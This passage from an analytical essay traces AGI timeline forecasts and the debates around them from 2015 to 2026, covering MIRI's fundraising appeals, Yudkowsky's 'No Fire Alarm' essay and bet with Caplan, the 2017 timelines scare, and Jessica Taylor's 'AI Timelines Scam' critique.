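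MIRI also wrote in the update that its researchers had no consensus on timelines, but that their combined estimate gave a "medium-to-high probability" that the research community would not have developed AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

MIRI attached no number to "medium-to-high", but its earlier figures help to estimate one. The straight line through the FAQ's dates gives about 29% by 2035. If "moderately higher" meant 35% to 45%, the chance of no AGI by 2035 would be 55% to 65%, which fits "medium-to-high" well enough. Extending the line from there at the same slope would put the median between 2038 and 2044. This reconstruction suggests a revision of several years rather than decades, though the FAQ's milestone, a machine that can do most professions, may not be quite what MIRI meant by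 AGI.

In its December fundraiser, eight months later, MIRI (2017) gave no year for AGI. It attributed its expanded research plans to "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape". For more on these new views, it linked to the April update and to an October essay in which Yudkowsky argues for acting before AGI looks near. The closest MIRI came to a date in the appeal itself was to say that people will have to act in a hurry if there is a serious risk of an AGI catastrophe "over the next few decades". It gave no probability for this.

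Donors could not have learned from the appeal alone that staff now expected AGI sooner. "Strategic landscape" could refer to new funders or new companies, and nothing nearby mentions shorter timelines. The appeal linked to the April update, which reported that timelines had shortened, that staff disagreed, and that they still thought AGI might well not exist by 2035. The FAQ still gave the older figures.

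Even the update left the chance of AGI by 2035 anywhere from 20% to 60%, if "medium" can mean 40% and "high" 80%. For a donor, spreading gifts over twenty years looks sensible at 20%, but at 60% it looks like a poor plan compared with giving most of the money in the first five. MIRI mentions an "aggregated estimate", so it had evidently combined its researchers' estimates in some way, and publishing the number would have helped.

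The omission made MIRI look less alarmed than it was, so I wouldn't call any of this misleading in the usual sense. A fundraiser who wanted to exploit the new forecast would have put it in the first paragraph. MIRI did change its hiring plans. In 2016 it had meant to stop growing at 13 to 17 technical staff, but in December 2017 it expected to pass that level. It said this was because it could now use software engineers as well as independent researchers, so the new timelines were at most part of the explanation.

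### 2018 and 2019: haste without a date

On 22 November 2018, four days before its next fundraiser, MIRI published *2018 Update* (Soares 2018), a long account of its research that was also a recruitment pitch. Soares wrote that MIRI's view "implies that haste is essential". He immediately added that MIRI was "quite uncertain" about the deadline, although many staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress. Later in the post he said that many of his colleagues thought short timelines "at least plausible", but that they disagreed significantly. He didn't define "short timelines", a phrase that in 2018 often covered anything up to about 20 years.

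This expresses urgency and makes a claim about what is possible, but it gives no dates, so it doesn't conflict with the April 2017 forecast. MIRI had long held that safety research could take a very long time and that some discoveries must wait for others, so someone with that view could feel rushed even with twenty years to go. But Soares was asking programmers to leave their jobs and move to Berkeley, and many of them would probably have taken "haste" to imply a date much earlier than 2035.

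The same post gives better evidence of what Soares believed when it explains why MIRI would stop publishing most of its research. One worry was that a good theory of how to build safe AI might also help others build more powerful AI. Soares pointed out that this would matter less if existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, because MIRI's theories would then be less likely to influence work on making AI more powerful, and would matter mainly where they applied directly to deep learning systems. Secrecy is therefore most useful if AGI is far enough away for others to develop the ideas. Soares wrote that he wouldn't be comfortable with a plan that was safe only if timelines were short, so he must have taken longer timelines seriously. He also expected MIRI to remain at the center of an exciting period of research "for at least the next several years".

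The fundraiser that followed was mostly about budgets. MIRI (2018) set a target of $500,000 to cover the gap between what it had raised that year and what it expected to spend in 2019, and a higher target of $1.2 million in case it grew faster. It gave no date for AGI. The only sign of urgency about AI is a line from Soares's post, where he said MIRI wanted people who took seriously the problem of becoming less confused about AI alignment "(quickly!)".

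In December 2019 MIRI again gave no date and asked for $1 million to keep expanding its research team. Soares said that progress had been slower than expected and that he had hoped to have more exciting results sooner, though he expected some "reasonably soon". This would be an odd thing to tell donors if MIRI were trying to create a sense of emergency. For MIRI's strategy, the appeal referred readers to the 2018 post, which linked to the 2017 update in a footnote. A donor who wanted a date would have had to follow both links to find a vague estimate more than two and a half years old.

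MIRI did not explain in either fundraiser why it left out dates, and without them readers could not check its urgency. Soares said in 2018 that explaining MIRI's thinking to outsiders was no longer a priority, and a divided staff may have found it hard to agree on a number.

### Yudkowsky's bet on the end of the world

The most dramatic forecast that people could associate with MIRI in this period came from a bet. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He later explained in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that such bets are possible because the optimist pays first, which gives a pessimist who turns out to be right time to spend the money.

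Each man stands to gain or lose $100, but because of interest, these equal stakes don't imply that Yudkowsky thought AI was as likely as not to end humanity by 2030. Caplan pointed out that $100 invested at a real return of 5.5% a year would also grow to $200 by 2030, and said he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below that.

For Yudkowsky, the bet works like a loan that he repays only if the world survives. Let *p* be his probability that unaligned AI ends the world by 2030, and *r* the real interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow for 13 years. He breaks even when:

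(1 − *p*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³

With an interest rate of zero, *p* is 50%. At 2% it is 35%, and at 5.5% it is about zero, so even someone sure the world would survive would consider the bet a fair loan. His beliefs therefore can't be inferred from the terms alone.

Yudkowsky warned against reading the bet as a forecast. In a comment under the announcement, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016. One was against AlphaGo, whose success MIRI cited three months after his comment as a reason for shorter timelines. Because Caplan kept winning his bets, Yudkowsky asked to bet against him on something Yudkowsky very much wanted to lose. He wrote that the idea behind the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that readers might draw some conclusion from his gut feeling that a world still intact in 2030 was the most he could reasonably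 ask for.

If the bet did express a 50% forecast, it was far more pessimistic than anything MIRI had published. The line through the FAQ's dates gives only about a 21% chance that human-level AI would exist by 2030, and the chance that it would have killed everyone by then must be lower.

There is some reason to treat Yudkowsky's opinions as MIRI's. He founded the institute, and in December 2017 it sent donors to his essay for an account of "our new views", which makes the essay part of what MIRI told donors about AGI. His bet, however, doesn't count as MIRI's forecast. He made it in his own name, for $100 and partly as a joke, MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, and MIRI did not mention the bet in its 2017, 2018 or 2019 appeals. The bet is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was more worried about the 2020s than his colleagues were.

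### The appeals beside the forecasts

| Year | What the appeal said about time | MIRI's published view of AGI dates | Match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI to rival humans "sometime this century"; money now goes further than money later | Most researchers: about 10% by 2023, 50% by 2048. Soares: 90% interval of 2020 to 2095 | Match, but the appeal sounded calmer |
| 2016 | "15 years away, or 150 years" | Most researchers: about 10% by 2023, 50% by 2048 | Match, but the appeal sounded calmer |
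| 2017 | No year; links to the April update | "Medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035; AGI before then likelier than staff had thought | No conflict, but the appeal left out the change |
| 2018 | No year; "haste is essential" in the recruitment post | Short timelines "at least plausible"; no new figure | No conflict; too vague to test |
| 2019 | No year | Refers readers to the 2018 post | Nothing to compare |

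## The 2017 argument for acting before AGI looks near

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI recommended to donors that December. He argued that people should work on AGI safety now, without waiting for a sign that AGI is close. His argument didn't depend on a forecast. He gave no date for AGI and doubted that anyone could predict one more than a year or two ahead.

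The argument has four steps:

1. People hesitate to act on an ambiguous danger because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm gets them out of the building by making it socially acceptable to leave.
2. No sign short of AGI itself will do this for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute what the sign means.
3. Experts often believe a technology is decades away when it is only a few years away, so their calm doesn't show that there is time.
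4. People who wait for an agreed sign will therefore start too late to help much.

The argument also assumes that useful work is possible today. For that, Yudkowsky pointed to three research agendas from the previous few years.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence about embarrassment comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. In five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Someone reported it in the other three, or 38%, compared with the roughly 98% (1 − 0.25³) expected if each person had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone.

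Yudkowsky concluded that each person tries to look calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. Grace (2021), who led the surveys of AI researchers, responded to the essay at length in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She reported that Latané and Darley favored a slightly different explanation, in which calm company changes what people believe the smoke is. Participants who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. If they reported their thoughts accurately, they needed better evidence of danger more than permission to leave.

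Later research supports the general effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which a man became violent toward a woman. When he was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. These results fit Yudkowsky's view that ambiguity paralyzes groups, but suggest that people can act together without an alarm once a danger is clear enough.

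Real fire alarms don't reliably get people to leave either. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and the participant surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go. She thinks alarms work mainly by waking people who are asleep, or because a school or employer requires people to leave.

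### Could people agree on a warning sign?

On Grace's account, alarms work partly because someone decided beforehand what they would mean, and people could do the same for AI. In *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a set of early warning signs, which he called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars as good as human drivers, AI doctors, and programs that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He thought worrying about superintelligence was a distraction until one of these appeared, and that there would then be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

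*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence..."*, a post on LessWrong, objects that an AI able to do these things would already be close to human level. It compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun to spread. One commenter added that some safety knowledge is useful only if it comes early, such as knowing which line of AI research is most likely to produce systems that people can control.

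Waiting for the warning sign is reasonable only if the safety work takes less time than AGI takes to arrive after the sign. Etzioni assumed it would and Yudkowsky assumed it wouldn't, but neither estimated both lengths of time. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, partly supported Etzioni by arguing that developers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before they could deploy driverless cars and AI doctors, though those solutions might not work for AGI.

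Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs, starting from experts' judgments. Grace likewise suggested picking measurable benchmarks early and getting authorities to agree on what precautions should follow. A company or government could adopt such benchmarks even if everyone else still disagreed about AGI, so Yudkowsky's standard, a sign that everyone accepts, is stricter than necessary. Grace notes that several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Concern had spread from a small group of worried researchers who gathered evidence.

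The weakest part of the essay is its claim that people must choose between acting now and acting too late. Yudkowsky makes a good case that no single event will convince everyone, but that doesn't rule out acting in stages as the evidence improves.

### The Wright brothers and Fermi

To show that even leading experts can be surprised, Yudkowsky wrote that Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew two years later. The story comes from Wright's own speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, reproduced by Great Aviation Quotes, in which he said the experience had put him off prophecy ever since. It is reasonably well sourced, but Wright was recalling a private remark seven years later, while accepting a medal.

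Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939, three years before the physicist Enrico Fermi oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi was 90% confident that one was impossible with uranium. This comes from the recollections of another physicist, Leo Szilard, which If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells. Fermi called the idea "Nuts!" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, gave it a 10% chance. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, experiments by Szilard and Fermi in March 1939 showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. The two men then began trying to produce one. Fermi's doubt dates from the first weeks after American physicists learned of fission, and he didn't predict when a chain reaction would be achieved. Yudkowsky believed that Fermi later said fission power would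 take fifty years, which would fit Yudkowsky's argument much better, but he said he had lost the citation.

The episode is better evidence that people should prepare under uncertainty than that experts can't see what is coming. Rabi told Fermi that 10% is not a remote possibility if it means "we may die of it". Szilard recalled that Fermi wanted to be cautious by playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. His main precaution was to try to keep the results secret, which failed because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to delay publication.

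Yudkowsky also cited Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford was speaking of the means and knowledge then available, a qualification that Yudkowsky's essay left out. The qualification makes Rutherford's prediction look less foolish, but it also makes the quotation better support for Yudkowsky's view that AI researchers who say AGI is decades away are reporting how hard it would be with today's tools.

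His evidence from AI itself was an anecdote. At a conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, performance on the schemas improved unexpectedly but stayed below 80%. Neither prediction had been proved wrong when he wrote, so the anecdote shows that the experts were hesitant but not that they were mistaken.

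### Surprises chosen after the fact

In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion of the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one user objected that AI has had "the exact opposite problem", saying people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the user had been alive.

Choosing cases by their outcome can make experts look much worse than they are. Suppose they say that 100 technologies are decades away, and two arrive within five years. Someone who studied only those two would find the experts wrong every time, although the other 98 forecasts had not been proved wrong. The sample also leaves out technologies that experts expected, such as the 1969 Moon landing, which engineers had been working toward on a schedule.

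Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this, writing that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. He claimed that the forecast mostly expresses the feeling of not knowing how to build something, which is much the same whether the technology is near or far. If so, expert forecasts are weak evidence either way. But a few surprising cases can't establish that. Testing it would require a sample of forecasts chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

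One reader of the essay offered a simpler explanation for the surprises. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If a technology has a 5% chance of arriving each year, an expert can correctly expect it to take 20 years, even though it has a 23% chance of arriving within five (1 − 0.95⁵). This supports Yudkowsky's advice not to wait until experts call AGI imminent, but it also means that experts who were surprised weren't necessarily biased.

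### Urgency in any year

Someone could have made the same argument in 1967, when there was also no agreed sign that AGI was near and experts might have been wrong. But a donor who funded AGI safety then would have paid for research on machines very different from today's.

In reply, Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. This argument applies to any task that might take thirty years. But Russell's aliens have an arrival date, and Yudkowsky says nobody can give one for AGI.

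How much a delay costs depends on the probabilities that the essay leaves out. Suppose the necessary safety work takes 15 years and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year:

| Chance of AGI per year | AGI comes first if work starts now | AGI comes first if work starts in five years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 64% | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 7% | 10% | 2 percentage points |

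Waiting makes things worse in both cases, so the argument for starting early holds in any year. But waiting does more than four times as much harm in the first case as in the second. A student deciding whether to leave a doctorate needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and an appeal without a date doesn't help with that.

### What the essay gives donors a reason to do

The essay gives people a good reason not to wait for universal agreement before starting, but it does not show that AGI is near. Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't mean to say we know that AGI is imminent". MIRI left out this disclaimer when it promoted the essay in its newsletter, quoting the sentence before it and resuming partway through the sentence after it. MIRI may only have been saving space, and it still quoted the point that the number of missing insights is hard to guess. But subscribers read that the present uncertainty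 would probably last "until very near the end", and that people who wait will act too late.

Some readers did take the essay as evidence about when AGI would arrive. One commented that it had raised their probability of short timelines from "very low to plausible". This can be reasonable, since someone who had ruled out early AGI only because experts seemed calm should become less sure on learning that the experts' calm is weak evidence. But Grace argues that people should correct for the pressure to look unworried and then judge the evidence, rather than rush into AI safety because no alarm will ever come.

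The essay doesn't show that any particular organization should get the money. Yudkowsky recalled that in MIRI's early days, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. He told students who meant to give later to donate about $5 every three months and never to the same organization twice in a row, so his advice didn't favor MIRI. He suggested that those who planned to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could devise and publish it.

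### Has there been an alarm since 2017?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can hold the kind of conversation that Etzioni had named as a canary. It probably helped change expert opinion, since the surveyed researchers forecast much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. But there was still no agreement that AGI was close. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once thought would show AGI was imminent. AI has since achieved them all, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

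The public statements of 2023 came closer to what Yudkowsky meant by an alarm. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anyone who feared looking foolish could now cite these statements. Grace had written in 2021 that a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person takes responsibility for the judgment. But the May statement gave no date for AGI and no instructions, and all three companies kept building more powerful models.

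Experts still disagreed in 2026. In February the article in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived. A few months later, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still thought it unlikely to arrive by 2039. They answered before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September, so their forecasts don't reflect that result. Yudkowsky has so far been right that impressive results would not settle when AGI would arrive. He overestimated how much embarrassment would keep people quiet, since by 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly warning of extinction.

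## Private forecasts, advice to quit jobs and the charge of a "timelines scam", 2017 to 2019

In October 2017 Yudkowsky declined to name a year for AGI, but many people around him had one in mind. Around that time, a number of AI safety researchers came to expect AGI within ten or twenty years, though few of them published a forecast. MIRI's April update was vague, so outsiders learned about the change mostly from friends, rumors and career advice. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine learning program three years earlier, published an essay calling the talk of AGI arriving soon a scam.

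### The scare of 2017

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls the episode the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalled that a couple of leading machine learning researchers in AI safety had begun arguing that AGI was about five years away, and that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had also frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill now thinks the five-year forecasters were broadly right about how AI would advance, but their dates were clearly too early.

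MacAskill was recalling events from eight years before, but one set of forecasts comes from records. Toby Ord then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2017 he asked colleagues there to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year. They did not see each other's curves. In December 2025 Ord posted the eight median dates: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, and leaving out any one person does not change it. Ord was one of the three who gave that year, and Bostrom did not take part.

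Six of the eight therefore thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. MIRI had sounded less confident of that in its April update, so the Oxford group may have expected AGI sooner. The survey of machine learning researchers published in May gave 2061, 27 years after Ord's middle date. Different milestones may explain some of that gap, since the survey's was demanding and Ord doesn't say how his colleagues defined AGI.

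Ord posted the numbers to rebut Yudkowsky, who had claimed that effective altruists at Oxford held long timelines. That gave him a reason to cite this exercise, but he reported the late dates as well as the early ones. He thinks the forecasts have held up well, although the earliest forecast date has already passed. MacAskill remembered Ord's median as 15 years, or 2032, which is two years off the date in Ord's records. Most recollections of this period can't be checked against records.

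People who were there disagree about how far the scare spread. About three years later, one researcher remembered a strong feeling among effective altruists that short timelines were more likely than not. The researcher also recalled that it had seemed unclear whether to encourage students to start doctorates in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they finished. A colleague replied that this mostly didn't match their experience. At a strategy event in the winter of 2017–18, short timelines had not seemed especially common, and the colleague could recall only a joke about finishing a doctorate before AGI. A third person had heard the worry about doctorates and guessed that it was more common in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Europe.

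### Why people kept quiet

One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but "demanded confidentiality". They feared that other actors would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. The participant named nobody, so outsiders can't check the account.

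It fits another account, from around the end of 2019. A member of the same community wrote that people had gone quiet about timelines around the time of the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, in January 2017, and that well-informed people had explicitly advised against sharing information on the subject. The writer compared the community to a herd running from a jaguar. Most of the animals run because the others do, which is often sensible, but here the leaders would not say what they had seen.

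While forecasts stayed private, rumors about them spread. One person remembered hearing that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" but couldn't find out who these people were or how short their timelines were. An anonymous post claimed that MIRI's leaders had taken their dates from a single machine learning researcher, but others who knew the people involved rejected this.

Some forecasts were already public. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016 that, judging from his own behavior, he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056.

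Outsiders could also misjudge a funder's timelines. Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy staff told him that Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, represented the view that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. Another participant in the 2025 discussion replied that many staff had medians less than 30 years away, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios in which AGI arrives sooner. If both are right, applicants were tailoring their proposals to a date that many of their readers considered too late.

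Someone who hides a forecast that AGI will arrive soon cannot be using it to win over the public. They could still use it in private to persuade a large donor or a promising recruit, and those conversations left almost no record.

### Critch's advice to quit

Some of these private views reached the public as career advice. Raemon (2018), in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, passed on the opinions of Andrew Critch, who had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and helped run an AI safety research center in Berkeley. Raemon, who writes on LessWrong under that name, had asked what people who wanted to donate to AI safety should do. Critch answered that anyone with three years of savings should quit their job, live on the money while studying AI full time, work out what needed doing, and do it.

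Raemon found this "a little extreme" and added caveats:

- The savings should cover three comfortable years, so that money worries don't crowd out thinking.
- The study itself should take between about six months and two years.
- The advice suits people who can already direct their own study toward a vague goal and who aren't in the middle of something comparably important.
- The aim is to understand what is happening in AI, and readers need not become AI researchers.

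On Raemon's reading, the underlying idea was to build up your ability to think and act before giving away your last spare dollar.

The starkest remark about time, that "we may only have 10 years left", comes in a passage where Critch recommends smaller purchases that save time, such as larger monitors, taxis, food delivery and personal assistants. His argument for quitting jobs relied more on a shortage of people. He said he had more to do in the next six months than he could manage, and couldn't delegate it because few people understood both the technical work and the politics between organizations. In the same argument, he said he expected "serious changes of some sort" over the next ten years. Raemon paraphrased Critch in the first person in these passages and warned that Critch would probably be too busy to clarify them, so the wording may not be Critch's.

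"May only have" expresses a possibility, and the post gives no probability from Critch. Raemon's own forecast, also given in words, had moved over two years from "anywhere from 25-100 years" to ten years being plausible, twenty quite possible and thirty quite likely. That puts the probability of AGI before 2048 at well over half but leaves AGI by 2028 as only a possibility. A reader who took ten years as the forecast would have expected AGI sooner than Raemon did. Raemon did try to discourage haste. After describing three miserable years spent feeling that the world was burning, the post ends by comparing ten or twenty years to a marathon.

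The advice also depends less on the date than it seems to. Two years of study would take up a fifth of the remaining time if AGI were ten years away, and a twentieth if it were forty. A near date is mainly a reason to start now instead of after the next promotion. Someone who quits and finds nothing useful to do loses their savings and salary whether AGI is near or far.

### Where the estimate came from

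Raemon admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of the forecast came from what smart and respected people seemed to think, and that there was a decent chance those people were in an information cascade, where people adopt an opinion because others hold it and each new convert looks like further evidence to the next person. Ten people's forecasts count as ten pieces of evidence, though possibly overlapping ones, if each person worked out the date, but as only one if nine of them trusted the first.

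The Oxford exercise only partly protects against this. Participants couldn't copy each other's curves on the day, but they were colleagues who had presumably discussed AGI before, and five of the eight medians fell between 2032 and 2035.

Raemon's other reasons were that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, suggested progress could be simpler and faster than people expected, and that companies probably had unannounced projects. The post credits the writer Sarah Constantin with the best argument against imminent AGI, that existing systems still showed no sign of understanding concepts or thinking deliberately about them.

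Raemon's inference from surveys is weaker. The dates researchers gave shifted so much with the wording of the question that Raemon concluded those who said "decades away" had no real model. That may be right, but it is a reason to give their dates less weight, not evidence that AGI is closer.

### Taylor's charge

Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam* in July 2019, labeling it as opinion backed by suggestive evidence. She argued that social pressures distort AI forecasts, especially toward early dates.

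She first argued that project leaders have a financial reason to promise early success, because funders value a project more if it will succeed soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, had predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain would exist by 2019. The European Union put in 1.3 billion euros, by Taylor's figure, and no such simulation followed.

Fear of rivals can also raise money. Taylor compared AI to the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, which helped justify building more American ones. She also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, which spent about $400 million on parallel computers for AI and is widely considered a failure. In conversations about AI risk, she had heard people say that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI, so responsible people had to build it first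 and plan in private so that nobody else got the wrong ideas.

Taylor's essay opens with an unnamed AI organization that expected AGI within about 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, arguing that revealing them would help others build it sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor ended her argument with the treatment of critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day were running into fundamental obstacles, and other researchers shunned him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to share his doubts about it. Some people replied that Marcus should offer an alternative, or take his complaints to the field instead of the press. Taylor thought the demand for an alternative was enough to keep early dates in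 circulation, because critics who must propose their own route to AGI before anyone listens can only replace one reason for expecting AGI with another.

She ended by citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years. In her view, people were "being duped into believing a lie".

She chose her historical cases by their outcome, as Yudkowsky did with his story of the Wright brothers. They show that inflated promises can attract money, but not how often forecasts of a near date are inflated. One commenter also objected that she had called the missile gap a "lie" when her linked source described only bad intelligence and political manipulation.

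### The replies

The most direct objection was that leading AI researchers had said publicly that AGI was far away. Commenters pointed to Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks. One commenter explained that researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding associated short timelines with hype, worried about the field's credibility when the hype ended, and saw long timelines as the respectable view.

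This weakened Taylor's third step in particular. LeCun was one of the people she had quoted against Marcus, yet he regularly told the public that machines were very far from real intelligence. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor she had also quoted, replied that he agreed with much of the essay but that she had taken him slightly out of context. He was considerably more skeptical about AGI than Marcus, who he thought tended to talk up AGI in the fairly near term. Taylor linked to his reply and added that she was accusing these critics only of enforcing norms that helped early forecasts persist, not of promoting such forecasts.

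The blogger Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had considered only one side of the incentives. He said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so business leaders' optimism had little to do with whether those people were right. Another commenter thought nonprofits and universities had even stronger incentives than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it. But a researcher can also gain by saying that AGI is remote and that narrower AI will transform the economy, which makes the work sound important without raising awkward questions about safety. Nobody in the exchange had a way to work out the combined effect of these pressures, and Alexander thought someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. Taylor disagreed, and said she had written about short timelines because the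 subject seemed important and she couldn't cover everything.

Alexander also objected to the word "scam" because people normally use it for deliberate deceit, and Taylor was applying it to people who might be honestly reporting a biased conclusion. She answered that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff had admitted to himself that he was lying, but he had still run a pyramid scheme. The comparison works for the victims, who lose their money either way, but less well for a donor deciding what to do next, because a sincere forecaster may respond to counterevidence and can explain the forecast when asked, while a swindler has to avoid the question.

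One commenter defended secrecy, arguing that if someone expects AGI soon because two techniques would fit together well, saying so might lead a reader to combine them. Another proposed a compromise in which forecasters would publish their probabilities and say what share of their reasoning they were withholding. That would have had few drawbacks, and it would have answered most of Taylor's complaint about forecasts that nobody can check.

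The most technical exchange may have been the most useful. Taylor defended a preliminary model that gave a 99% probability that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many "lifetimes" of experience as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. A critic put the probability at about 50%, with a 5% to 10% chance that it would take many fewer lifetimes than games. Much of their disagreement about dates came from their disagreement over this number, which knowing who profits from an early date doesn't help to settle.

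### What an argument from incentives can show

An incentive to say something makes the statement weaker evidence, sometimes much weaker. Suppose a reader gives AGI within 15 years a 30% chance and then hears an expert say it will happen. If experts say this 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader should move to about 66%. If money and status lead experts to say it 80% of the time when it is false, the reader should move only to about 33%. The statement is then almost no evidence for AGI within 15 years, but it still isn't a reason to go below 30%. Taylor's argument, if correct, is a reason to ignore speakers who have a stake in the answer and look at the technical evidence. It can't show that AGI is far away, and she said in reply to Alexander that she wasn't drawing the opposite conclusion from business leaders' mistakes.

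Calling a forecast a lie requires evidence that the speaker privately believed something else, and Taylor offered none. The little evidence that has emerged since suggests that safety researchers, at least, believed their forecasts. The Oxford staff wrote down early dates in an exercise that nobody published for eight years, when they had no donor to impress, and the hosts of the 2018 talk reportedly tried to keep their short timelines quiet. Eight people at one institute can't represent the whole field, let alone technology executives or Taylor's unnamed organization.

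Private forecasts can still be biased. A person can sincerely believe a date that came from a cascade, or from years among colleagues whose work would matter more if AGI were near. Taylor and Raemon disagreed less about this than their tone suggests, since Raemon had volunteered the same suspicion about his own numbers a year earlier.

Six years after the essay, one commenter wrote in the thread that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. They conceded that people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that the world underrated it, whatever their motives, although "AGI" may have been the wrong name for what was coming. This counts against dismissing the promoters because of their incentives, but it doesn't show that every date they gave was right. The researchers who argued for five years in 2017 were predicting AGI by about 2022, and the executives' ten years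 run until 2029.

In 2019, one of Taylor's critics suggested a better test, which was to ask AI researchers which opinions about timelines they would feel uncomfortable stating in public. If more of them were hiding late forecasts than early ones, that would have directly supported her account of the pressure.

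## 80,000 Hours' career advice, 2016 to 2026

80,000 Hours gives career advice full time and reaches many more people than the single blog post containing Critch's advice to quit. It has published pages about AI since at least 2016. The early ones put the arrival of superhuman AI sometime this century. In March 2025, the group told readers that AGI by 2030 was plausible and reorganized its work around that possibility. In early 2026, it replaced 2030 with a later, less specific date.

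### 2016 to 2022: "sometime during this century"

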